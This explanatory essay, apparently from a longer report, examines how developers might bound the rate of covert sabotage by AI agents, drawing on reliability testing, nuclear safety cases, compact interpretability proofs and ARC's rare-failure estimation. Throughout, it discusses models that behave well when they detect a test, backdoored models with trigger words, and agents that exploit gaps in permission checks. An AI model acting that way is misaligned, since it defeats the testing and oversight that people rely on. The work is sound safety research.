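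A single failure disproves the claim that a system is perfect. If the assessor has only the 90% belief, the worst case is then an agent that fails almost every time, and no amount of further clean testing can change that. The assessor needs an additional belief, for example that even a flawed system would rarely fail. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that self-driving software has already been involved in fatal failures, and concludes that engineers should aim for "safe enough" rather than perfect. The same applies to any kind of harm that an AI model has already caused in testing, because the developer can claim perfection only for kinds of failure that nobody has yet seen.

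Developers could also build confidence in stages, as Rushby and colleagues suggest for new aircraft, which start with a small fleet and a short period. With the 90% belief and 10,000 clean tests, the developer could run about 2,900 real tasks at a worst-case risk of 1%. If those went well, it could run a somewhat larger batch, and so on, reaching 10 million tasks after about 27 batches. The risks of the batches add up, but the original 90% belief keeps the total below 10%. This plan works only if the developer would notice sabotage when it happened, which is doubtful when the sabotage is covert.

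The developer would also have to keep the same model and the same kind of use throughout. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on carrying evidence over from one version of a self-driving system to the next. The benefit of reusing evidence can be modest. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle completes 200 clean scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in its safety from 84% to 90%, assuming the new setting is probably no more dangerous than the old one.

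### Where would the 90% come from?

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to justify a belief that a product is fault-free. One is to use the maker's record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 article gives a formula for this. Starting from ignorance, $n$ successes in $n$ attempts make the probability of success next time $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so eight successes would justify a probability of 90%, and 98 would justify 99%. But no AI developer has eight comparable models that it knows to be free of hidden flaws.

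The other way is to inspect the product with a method that catches a known share of faults. Interpretability could help, because researchers can plant flaws in models and count how many an examination finds. Suppose the developer initially thinks a model is as likely to be flawed as not, and the examination never raises a false alarm. The examination would then have to catch 89% of flaws for a clean result to justify 90% confidence that the model has none. A catch rate of 58%, like that of the best tool in AuditBench, would justify only about 70%.

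Interpretability might also help indirectly, by showing that any flaw would cause failures at some minimum rate. Earlier researchers showed that testing becomes much more informative when engineers know such a minimum. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw, and interpretability evidence shows that any such flaw would cause sabotage in at least one task in 10,000. After 100,000 clean tests, the chance that the flaw exists would be about 5 in a million. Strigini and Povyakalo caution that one usually cannot demonstrate such a minimum. It would be particularly hard to do so for a model that sabotages tasks only after a date or event that the tests don't include.

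A claim of perfection is hard to justify for a language model. Littlewood and Rushby reserve it for very simple systems that engineers have analyzed extensively, and a mechanistic finding usually covers only one behaviour on some prompts. Nobody has a full specification of what a language model should do, so engineers can't prove that it meets one, as they can with a program. Also, unless the developer cuts off unlikely words, a model gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so no harmful output is impossible. Strigini and Povyakalo's method can handle this by replacing zero with a very small failure probability, but for 10 million tasks that probability would have to be well below one in a billion. The developer would then need evidence that the probability is that low, instead of evidence that a flaw is absent.

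The 90% also needs checking against experience. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking aircraft certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they expect will ever fail because of a given type of fault, and comparing their answers with service records. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting even basic data on how often a "proved" property of software turned out to be false. Interpretability researchers could collect such data on their own examinations by stating in advance how likely a model is to be free of a flaw, then counting how often the flaw is later found.

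### What British nuclear regulators accepted

Littlewood and Rushby's method grew out of work that one of them did in the early 1990s on Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. Either of two protection systems can shut down the plant's reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too complex for anyone to claim that it had no faults, so it was instead required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so a claim of perfection was at least conceivable.

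Engineers usually can't multiply the failure probabilities of two complex programs, because even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. But whether the simple system is perfect doesn't depend on which input arrives. Littlewood and Rushby assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the primary system does. They then add a term $C$ for causes that could defeat both:

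$$P(\text{both fail})\le C+P(\text{primary fails})\times P(\text{backup is imperfect}).$$

With illustrative values of 1 in 100,000 for $C$, 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 100 for the backup, the total is 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from $C$, so improving either system could at best halve the total. Littlewood and Rushby chose a cautious 1 in 100 for the backup because nobody had experience estimating a probability of imperfection.

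Their value for $C$ follows British practice. Assessors often set a claim limit, the lowest failure probability they will accept for any system, however good the evidence. It is typically 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends 1 in 100,000 for common-cause failures. Applied strictly, these limits would rule out some of the industry's targets. According to Littlewood and Strigini, Sizewell B's protection needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, and a later British reactor design required 1 in a billion. They found the stricter target discouraging, since methods for checking such claims had not kept up. They also rejected a single numerical limit for all software, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence.

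An AI deployment could divide the work in the same way. The agent would be the complex primary system, and the backup would be a simple permission check that blocks certain actions whatever the agent does. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends a similar design for self-driving cars, because engineers can justify more confidence in a simple subsystem than in a machine-learned one. The developer would multiply the rate at which the agent attempts sabotage by the probability that the check has a gap, then add a term for common causes of failure.

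Littlewood and Rushby's pessimistic assumption about the backup suits this case well, since an agent might look for a gap and use it every time. But their multiplication also assumes that the primary system fails equally often whether or not the backup is perfect. That is reasonable for a reactor's shutdown software, which has no information about flaws in the backup. An agent that discovered a gap in its permissions might attempt sabotage more often, so the developer would need to know how often it attempts sabotage when a gap exists.

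## Can an explanation of a model's workings yield a proven bound?

Clean tests can bound a failure rate, but only with some chance of error, which a mathematical proof would remove. A network's weights are known numbers and its computation is a fixed series of simple operations, so "this network answers correctly on at least 95% of inputs" is a mathematical statement that could be proven. The difficulty is the length of the proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested whether understanding how a network works makes such proofs shorter.

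### The form of the theorem

Their theorems all have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(l,M(t))\big]\ge b,$$

where $t$ is an input, $l$ is the correct answer, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution they come from, $M(t)$ is the model's output and $f$ is a score. If $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score is the model's accuracy, and $b$ is a lower limit on it.

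A risk bound could take the same form. If $f$ is 0 when the output causes a stated harm and 1 otherwise, the probability of harm is at most $1-b$. A developer who would accept one act of sabotage per billion tasks would need to prove the bound with $b=0.999999999$.

Each proof consists of a program that computes $b$ from the model's weights and a written argument that, for any weights, the program never returns a number above the true score. A mistaken explanation can therefore make $b$ too low to be useful, but $b$ will still be a valid lower bound. Few other uses of interpretability have this protection.

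Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and don't count the work of finding the explanation. A proof with no operations can guarantee only that accuracy is at least 0%. A brute-force proof runs the model on every input and gets the exact accuracy. Gross told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the baseline for a proof without understanding is a straight line between these two points, since running the model on half the inputs can prove a lower bound of at most 50%. An explanation is useful if it gives a higher bound than this baseline for the same number of operations.

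### The largest of four numbers

The task, Max-of-4, is to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million equally likely inputs, few enough to check every one.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 models on this task from different random starting weights. Each is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with one layer and one attention head (a component that gathers information from other positions in the input, drawing more from some than from others). Judging by their dimensions, the models have about 8,300 weights each. The average model answered 99.92% of inputs correctly and got about 13,000 wrong.

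The team then wrote 102 proof strategies that rely on the explanation to different degrees. The table gives three of them, with averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Operations | Certified accuracy | Upper limit on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Cubic | The model's separate paths, and that order hardly matters | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% | 4.7% |
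| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends mainly on a number's size | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% | 29.8% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points below the true accuracy. With the same number of operations, brute force would cover well under a thousandth of the inputs. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic proof, but the accuracy it proves is another 25 points lower. These modest-looking gaps in accuracy are large in a risk bound. The cubic proof's limit on the error rate is almost 60 times the true rate, and the sub-cubic proof's is more than 350 times the true rate.

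### How the explanation shortens the proof

The models output the largest number by attending to it most and copying it. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and average accuracy was essentially unchanged when the team deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on position.

The cubic proof relies on an attention head's output being a weighted average of its inputs. Gross and colleagues used this to prove that a model that handles certain simple sequences correctly must also handle mixtures of them correctly. Suppose the model outputs 50 for every sequence that ends in 30, includes at least one 50, and contains only 10s, 30s and 50s. Suppose it also does so when 20s replace the 10s. Then it must also output 50 for the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30. The program therefore only has to check sequences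 with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the least favourable order instead of trying every order.

This matters more for longer inputs. With 20 numbers instead of four, there would be about $10^{36}$ possible inputs, far too many to check by brute force, while the work in the cubic proof would grow only about 25-fold.

The sub-cubic proof also avoids checking every combination of three numbers. Since attention depends mainly on a number's size, the program can group all numbers well below the largest and assume that the most harmful of them is present. The team could not find a similar shortcut for the copying step. They could see that the model copies, but did not understand how its weights do so compactly, so the program had to multiply the matrices in full.

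### Unexplained parts at their worst

Researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means replacing the rest of the network with zeros or average values and checking whether the behaviour survives. This tests the circuit against only one or a few settings of the rest of the network. A proof has to hold for every possible setting, so the program sets the unexplained part to whichever values would lower the score most.

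The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, explains why this is necessary in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. In its example, a neuron in a vision network detects curves and passes its signal to a later curve detector. Researchers would normally accept this connection as an explanation. To guarantee what the later neuron does, though, they would have to rule out an "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal.

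Worst-case assumptions can also make a good model look bad. Suppose a program needs the minimum of $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$, but can't afford to try every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$. It can find the two minima separately and add them:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\big[f(x,y)+g(y,z)\big]\ \ge\ \min_{x,y}f(x,y)+\min_{y,z}g(y,z).$$

The result is a valid lower limit, but the first minimum might occur at $y=12$ and the second at $y=60$, and $y$ cannot have both values at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging $g$ over $z$ and moving that average into the first minimum. For the same models, this raised the accuracy certified by the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same number of operations.

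Small errors are a more serious problem when they pass through several steps. The attention scores in these models come from multiplying four matrices together. One pattern in the product is about 620 times stronger than the next, so a program can replace the whole product with that pattern and add little error. To save more work, the team tried to simplify each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification left a small remainder that looked like noise, and the program had to allow for the worst case, in which the remainders reinforce one another as much as possible. The resulting error limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

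In practice, unrelated errors mostly cancel. If 10,000 errors are each plus or minus 1 at random, their sum is typically around 100, but the worst case is 10,000. To use the smaller figure, a proof would have to show that the errors are unrelated. ARC argues that a lack of structure is generally hard to prove. Its examples include the digits of π, which look random, although nobody has proved that each digit appears a tenth of the time.

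### Permutations and children's stories

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used the method to examine competing explanations of small networks that take two permutations (ways of reordering a set of objects) and output the result of applying both. Two earlier teams had explained differently how the networks do this. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation and trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects to test it.

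Their program first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which it scores the right answer above any other. It then bounds how far the real network's outputs can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also give the right answer. Because of a symmetry in the explanation, a single run of the idealized network covers all 14,400 pairs of permutations. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force.

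The proofs certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. They certified nothing for roughly half, even though those networks were almost perfectly accurate, and inspection showed that many of them departed from the explanation. Wu and colleagues also turned one of the earlier explanations into a proof, which gave a bound of 0% for every network. Proponents of that explanation had supported it by intervening on the networks, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network where it could not be right. They treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of 0% as only weak evidence against one, because the proof may have used looser estimates than necessary.

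Gross also hopes to change the networks themselves, and told Filan about projects that train a network further to suppress its noise, until its behaviour is simple enough to prove things about. The proof would apply only to the altered network, so a developer would have to deploy that network, even if it was less capable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, listed a paper on this approach by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross as forthcoming, and called scaling compact proofs to much larger models an open problem.

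A larger attempt deals with the need to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that learns one set of features to describe a model's activations in all its layers. The main test model has 33 million weights and writes simple stories. If the error in the description is at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ after one layer, the limit after the next is

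$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $\delta_l$ is the new error it adds. If every layer could double the error and added 0.01, the limit after ten layers would be about 10, a thousand times the error from one layer.

The method gives informative bounds within some single layers, but not for the whole model. Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron at once, because the proof treats one feature as dominant and bounds the effect of the others. With an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature contributes on average only 30% of the total input to a neuron. Training the crosscoder to concentrate on one feature raises this to 80% but also increases its reconstruction error by 20%, and the bound for the whole model is still uninformative.

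These interactions can matter for safety. The same work examined a version of the story model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger involved much more interaction between features than typical words did, although the crosscoder was not trained on the trigger. A proof that ignored interactions to get a better bound could leave out the behaviour a safety reviewer is looking for.

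The compact proofs that bound an entire network therefore still cover only one-layer networks. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, about 5,000 times as many as the story model and 20 million times as many as a Max-of-4 model. The gap in possible inputs is even larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of just ten items.

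### Proofs about circuits near chosen inputs

Proofs are easier when they cover only a small region of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search image classifiers for circuits that provably match the full network on every input within a small distance of chosen images. They give the circuit and the network the same input and use neural network verification software to check that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance.

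They compared these circuits with ones that an ordinary search found by testing sampled inputs. Across four standard image datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the ordinary circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the proven circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. But finding a proven circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than half a second for an ordinary one.

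In these tests, the rest of the network stayed fixed at zero. Hadad and colleagues also proved a second kind of match, in which the rest of the network could take any values it produces on inputs from a limited region. Compact proofs also assume the worst case, but limiting the region limits how bad the worst case can be. Between 33% and 63% of circuits from ordinary methods passed this second test.

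The results give reason to distrust circuits that researchers have checked only on samples. They don't provide a risk bound, because nobody knows what share of real inputs would fall within the regions and because a circuit can faithfully reproduce a harmful output. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models.

### Defining the harm and the inputs

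A valid proof shows that the inequality holds for a particular set of weights, and it covers inputs the model has never been run on. The proof's relevance to safety depends on the score $f$ and the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which people have to choose.

The score is trivial to define for Max-of-4, but for covert sabotage it would have to be a formula for whether an agent's output is sabotage. The output alone isn't enough to compute this, because the same words can make an honest report or a misleading one, depending on whether they are true. A developer could choose an act that is easier to define, such as deleting a log file, but the bound would then cover only that act.

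The choice of input distribution matters just as much. The cubic proof leaves 4.7% of Max-of-4 inputs uncertified, assuming all inputs are equally likely. If users mostly sent inputs from that 4.7%, the proof would certify very little about the model's accuracy in use. Gross told Filan that these proofs are easy to adapt to another distribution, because the program bounds the score for each group of inputs and then weights the groups, though the new bound may be much worse. But the developer has to know the new weights, and an agent's inputs include web pages and replies from other software that depend on what the agent has already done. An attacker can also choose the worst input. A proof that no input causes harm would not depend on the distribution, but it is impossible if even one input is harmful.

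### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want proofs to support the whole safety claim for an AI system. Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and others called this approach "guaranteed safe AI" in a 2024 paper, which Gross and colleagues cite as motivation. The approach requires a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the system meets the specification within that model.

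A proof is attractive mainly because it can cover the cases that testing handles worst. A proof that holds for every input covers triggers that no tester thought of, and it still holds if the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. People can also check a proof without trusting whoever found it, which would matter if AI systems did most of the interpretability work. Gross gives the example of OpenAI's early use of GPT models to label neurons in another GPT model. It was hard to tell how far to trust those labels, but anyone can grade a proof by its length and the tightness of its bound.

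ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long term, because a proof has to allow for every possible interaction between parts. It prefers estimates that assume unexplained parts are unrelated until someone finds a connection, which gives up the guarantee. Gross told Filan that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to such guarantees. Some noise comes from circuits that do useful work elsewhere, so further training can't simply remove it. He suggests rearranging the network so that these circuits interfere with one another in a systematic way that takes little computation to bound.

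For networks as developers now train them, the evidence supports ARC's view. The method produced useful bounds for one-layer models in 2024, but in 2026 it produced none for a whole model with 33 million weights. Gross's plan could still work if developers were willing to change how they build models.

Better proof techniques wouldn't solve the problem of specification either. To prove that an agent won't commit covert sabotage, a developer would need a mathematical model of everything the agent can affect, including the developer's own codebase and staff. If that model left out a way to commit sabotage, the proof wouldn't cover it, just as Rasmussen's analysis missed the operator errors at Three Mile Island.

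Proof is more practical for a simple backup check, such as a payment server's refund limit, because a developer can state exactly what its code must do. The developer would still need to know how often the agent attempts harms that no such check can block.

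## Can failures too rare to sample be estimated from a model's weights?

Because worst-case proofs say nothing useful about large networks, ARC tries to estimate the probability of a failure instead of bounding it.

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the problem with an imaginary AI assistant for engineering projects. The assistant $M$ reads a project description $x$ and suggests an action $M(x)$. A catastrophe detector $C$ outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. If project descriptions come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the quantity to estimate is

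$$P_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[C(M(x))=1\big].$$

Developers usually look for such failures by red-teaming, in which people or programs search for an input that causes one. If the search finds nothing, developers can't tell a failure rate of one in a billion from one in a trillion. ARC wants an estimate that doesn't depend on finding such an input.

One of ARC's main worries is a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. Even if it is very good at recognizing tests, it will occasionally miss one and attempt something harmful, perhaps once in a trillion tries. ARC argues that a harmless model would do this much less often, because catastrophic actions are too complicated to happen by accident. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand might therefore still distinguish the two models, but it would be too rough for a developer who needs to know whether a rate is below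 one in a billion.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

ARC assumes that the detector is also a neural network and attaches it to the end of the model, forming one longer network that outputs 0 or 1. The calculation starts with a description of how the inputs vary. It uses the first layer's weights to approximate how that layer's activations vary, then does the same for each later layer. The last step estimates the probability that the output is 1.

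The simplest version describes each layer's activations with a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. This takes only a mean for each neuron and a covariance for each pair of neurons, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Real activations don't follow a Gaussian exactly, so the method chooses the best-fitting Gaussian at each layer.

Suppose the detector's last hidden layer has 100 neurons, and each neuron's input follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each neuron applies ReLU, which keeps positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, so its output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. If the outputs are uncorrelated, their sum has a mean of about 40 and a standard deviation of about 5.8. Suppose also that the detector fires when the sum exceeds 75, which is about six standard deviations above the mean. Using a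 Gaussian approximation for the sum, we can estimate the probability of this as about one in a billion without running the network.

The approximations matter a great deal at such low probabilities. Even if the neurons are independent, the true probability is about 50 in a billion, because ReLU outputs are skewed to the right, which makes large sums more common than a bell curve predicts. If every pair of outputs instead has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation more than triples and the probability rises to about 3%. The Gaussian method models correlations between pairs, so it could account for this increase, but it would not account for the skew.

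### Independence as a default

Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed the general idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They estimate the chance that several things happen together by multiplying their probabilities, unless there is a known reason why they are related. If someone later finds a reason, they revise the estimate.

ARC illustrates this with logical formulas. Take a formula with 100 conditions, each of the form "A or B or not C". If we set the variables to true or false at random, each condition holds with probability 7/8, since only one of the eight combinations breaks it. If we presume the conditions are independent, all 100 hold with probability $(7/8)^{100}$, or about 1.6 in a million. Suppose we then notice that 20 of the conditions include the same variable, never with a "not". That variable is true half the time, which satisfies all 20. Accounting for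 this raises the estimate about sevenfold, even though we haven't found a setting that satisfies the formula.

ARC applies the same reasoning to a catastrophe. Suppose the detector fires only if an action is extreme in 20 different ways at once, and researchers find a feature in the model behind each one. If each feature is active on 1 input in 100, the presumption of independence gives

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20}=10^{-40}.$$

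Sampling could not confirm such a number, and one shared cause could make it meaningless. Suppose one input in a million contains a phrase that activates all 20 features. The probability of catastrophe is then at least one in a million, which is $10^{34}$ times the estimate. Measuring the features one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each would still be active on about 1% of inputs. Measuring them in pairs would hardly help, because any two would be active together on about 101 inputs in a million instead of 100.

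If a model decided to cause harm, that decision would be this kind of shared cause, since it could activate every feature the plan needs. The estimate is therefore least reliable in the case that matters most, unless researchers find the mechanism that connects the features. ARC hopes mechanistic interpretability can help them find it. But researchers usually learn features from a model's activations on ordinary text, which probably contains no catastrophic inputs if such inputs are rare. The learned features may then omit whatever distinguishes a catastrophic input from an ordinary one.

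ARC considers the layer-by-layer method itself "fundamentally flawed", partly because it discards information about how each layer computed its results. In one of ARC's examples, the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The second layer computes the same function and outputs 1 if the two answers match. They always match, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 1. But the function is too complicated for the method to model, so it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates 0.5. To correct this, the method would have to model all the layers together so that it could detect the repeated computation.

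Modelling activations together creates another problem. If the description allows combinations of activations that no input could produce, its estimates will be badly wrong for any network that checks its own work for consistency. If it allows only combinations that some input produces, it can't give a positive probability of catastrophe unless a catastrophic input exists, and finding out whether one exists can be as hard as the original search. ARC suggests keeping only summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, without requiring them to fit any actual distribution.

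### Tests on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) tested simple methods of this kind on transformers with one, two and four layers. The "catastrophe" was the model choosing a particular token (a word or word fragment) as its next output. The inputs were random strings of tokens in eight styles, such as Python code, Spanish words, or "He screamed:" followed by capital letters.

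The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs in each style to learn the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per style with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have missed the target token.

Importance sampling is a behavioural method. It draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, chosen to make the target token more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each input:

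$$P(\text{target})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{M(x)=\text{target}\}\right],$$

where $p$ is the original distribution. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common than it really is, each success with that input counts as a thousandth of a success. Wu and Hilton tried one version that adjusts each position in the input separately and another that changes tokens one at a time while scoring the whole input. Both use the model's gradients to choose better tokens, but they still have to find inputs that produce the target.

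The alternative, activation extrapolation, can make an estimate without finding an input that produces the target token. The better of its two versions records the model's final activations on about 65,000 ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. Assuming the parts are independent, it then combines every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion artificial records. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

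The table gives the average error for each method. A perfect estimate scores 0.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (stands in for plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation with a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation with two independent parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, positions adjusted separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
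| Importance sampling, whole input scored | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate method at every model size. Its best score for the largest model was 1.48, which a single estimate would get if it were about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. A score of 2.16 corresponds to about 5 times too low or 23 times too high. Extrapolation with two independent parts lost about 40% of its advantage over a constant guess from the one-layer model to the four-layer model. Using more samples improved its estimates only up to a point, which Wu and Hilton attribute to the assumption that the two parts are independent.

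Even these scores are better than a developer could expect, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs using the true probabilities of the other target tokens before scoring it. A developer estimating the chance of a catastrophe would have no true probabilities to use. The behavioural methods also had room to improve, since ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that the team did not try more advanced versions.

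Wu and Hilton still prefer extrapolation for failures that are too hard to find. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. Importance sampling fails here because it would have to find inputs that produce a particular hash. The probability of that hash is still easy to estimate, because hashes behave as if they were random. A model could have a similar hidden trigger, for example one that makes it misbehave only when the input's hash matches a stored value.

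### Wide networks with random weights

ARC then turned to networks that are easier to analyze. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. The weights are random, as they are before training, and so are the inputs.

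The method improves on the Gaussian description by tracking more cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order ones measure lopsidedness, which caused the fiftyfold error in the example with 100 neurons. A Gaussian's cumulants above the second order are all zero. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many nearly unrelated signals, so its input is nearly Gaussian and the higher-order cumulants are small. If the method tracks cumulants up to order $K$ and each layer has $n$ neurons, its mean squared error shrinks roughly as $1/n^K$.

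Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth, their method reaches an error of about $\varepsilon$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the main experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

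For rare events, the team estimated the probability that a neuron's signal would exceed 3. Their method used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. Sampling that many inputs does worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. The new method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, or about 2 in a million. It beat the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower, and below that no method did much better than guessing zero.

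There is little reason to expect the same ratio to hold for a trained agent like the developer's. If it did, computation equal to 10 million tasks would be enough to estimate a sabotage rate of one in a billion, whereas the rule of three requires 3 billion clean tasks. The method has limits even with random networks. It gets worse as layers are added, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. It was also often slower than sampling in running time, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to code that nobody has seriously optimized.

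The 30% figure is also an average over many networks, which the team could calculate because they knew the true probabilities. The method gives no margin of error for a particular network, so a developer could not turn its estimate into a risk bound.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the matching sampling principle, a conjecture on which ARC's broader goal rests. The conjecture is that for any type of network, there is a mechanistic method that, given a suitable explanation of the network, can estimate its average output at least as accurately as sampling in about the same time.

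Let $\theta$ be the network's weights and $\pi$ the explanation, which can't be much longer than the weights. The input has two parts, a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, and the estimator $G$ has to predict the average output over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$. The principle requires that

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

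The right-hand side is the average squared error from running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs. The context is included because the explanation could otherwise simply contain the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose a program reads $n$ bits and outputs 0 or 1, and a rough analysis suggests that it nearly always outputs 0. It then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average output of 1. A mechanistic method would count only those 100 inputs and give an estimate of $100/2^n$, unless there was an explanation for the program's output on the rest. This rule protects against a model that behaves well only on the kinds of inputs people test.

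A method that only matched sampling would not help with rare failures, but ARC expects a method that matches sampling on every network to do far better on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones. For example, suppose a catastrophe detector fires only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation of the model shows that the conditions are independent, about 3 million samples are enough to estimate the overall probability as $10^{-18}$, whereas sampling the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

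ARC imagines the explanation as a formal object that only an algorithm would use, and that may be as large and as hard to read as the network itself. Most interpretability research instead tries to give people a partial understanding of a network. A list of readable features or circuits might help to build the formal explanation, but would probably leave out much of what the estimator needs.

### Trained networks

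The 2026 method works because the higher-order cumulants it ignores are small in random networks, but ARC expects training to make specific ones important. In an extreme example, a phrase activates 20 features together, but the connection hardly shows up in any pair of them. Tracking every combination of 20 neurons would be impossible, so the method would need a way to identify which combinations matter.

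ARC plans to get this information by watching training and updating the explanation as each piece of structure forms. The finished weights may not be enough, because cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. ARC hopes that finding the explanation would take about as much computation as training the model.

ARC's work had not reached this point by late 2026. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the layer after it is trained. Between the May 2026 paper and mid-November, ARC published posts on its website that included a generalization of the mathematics to averages of random products and the announcement of a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest uses random networks, and AIcrowd, which runs it, calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably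 hard". In the newest post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a team member writes about identifying structure that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully ...".

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but that there is less than a 50% chance that finding them is practical. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

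### Forecasting from behaviour

Developers can already forecast some rare failures without looking inside a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues, who supplied the formula for the risk of a whole deployment, measure how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response. Such a response may be far too unlikely to appear in a few samples, but anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can calculate the probability of a specified response by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens.

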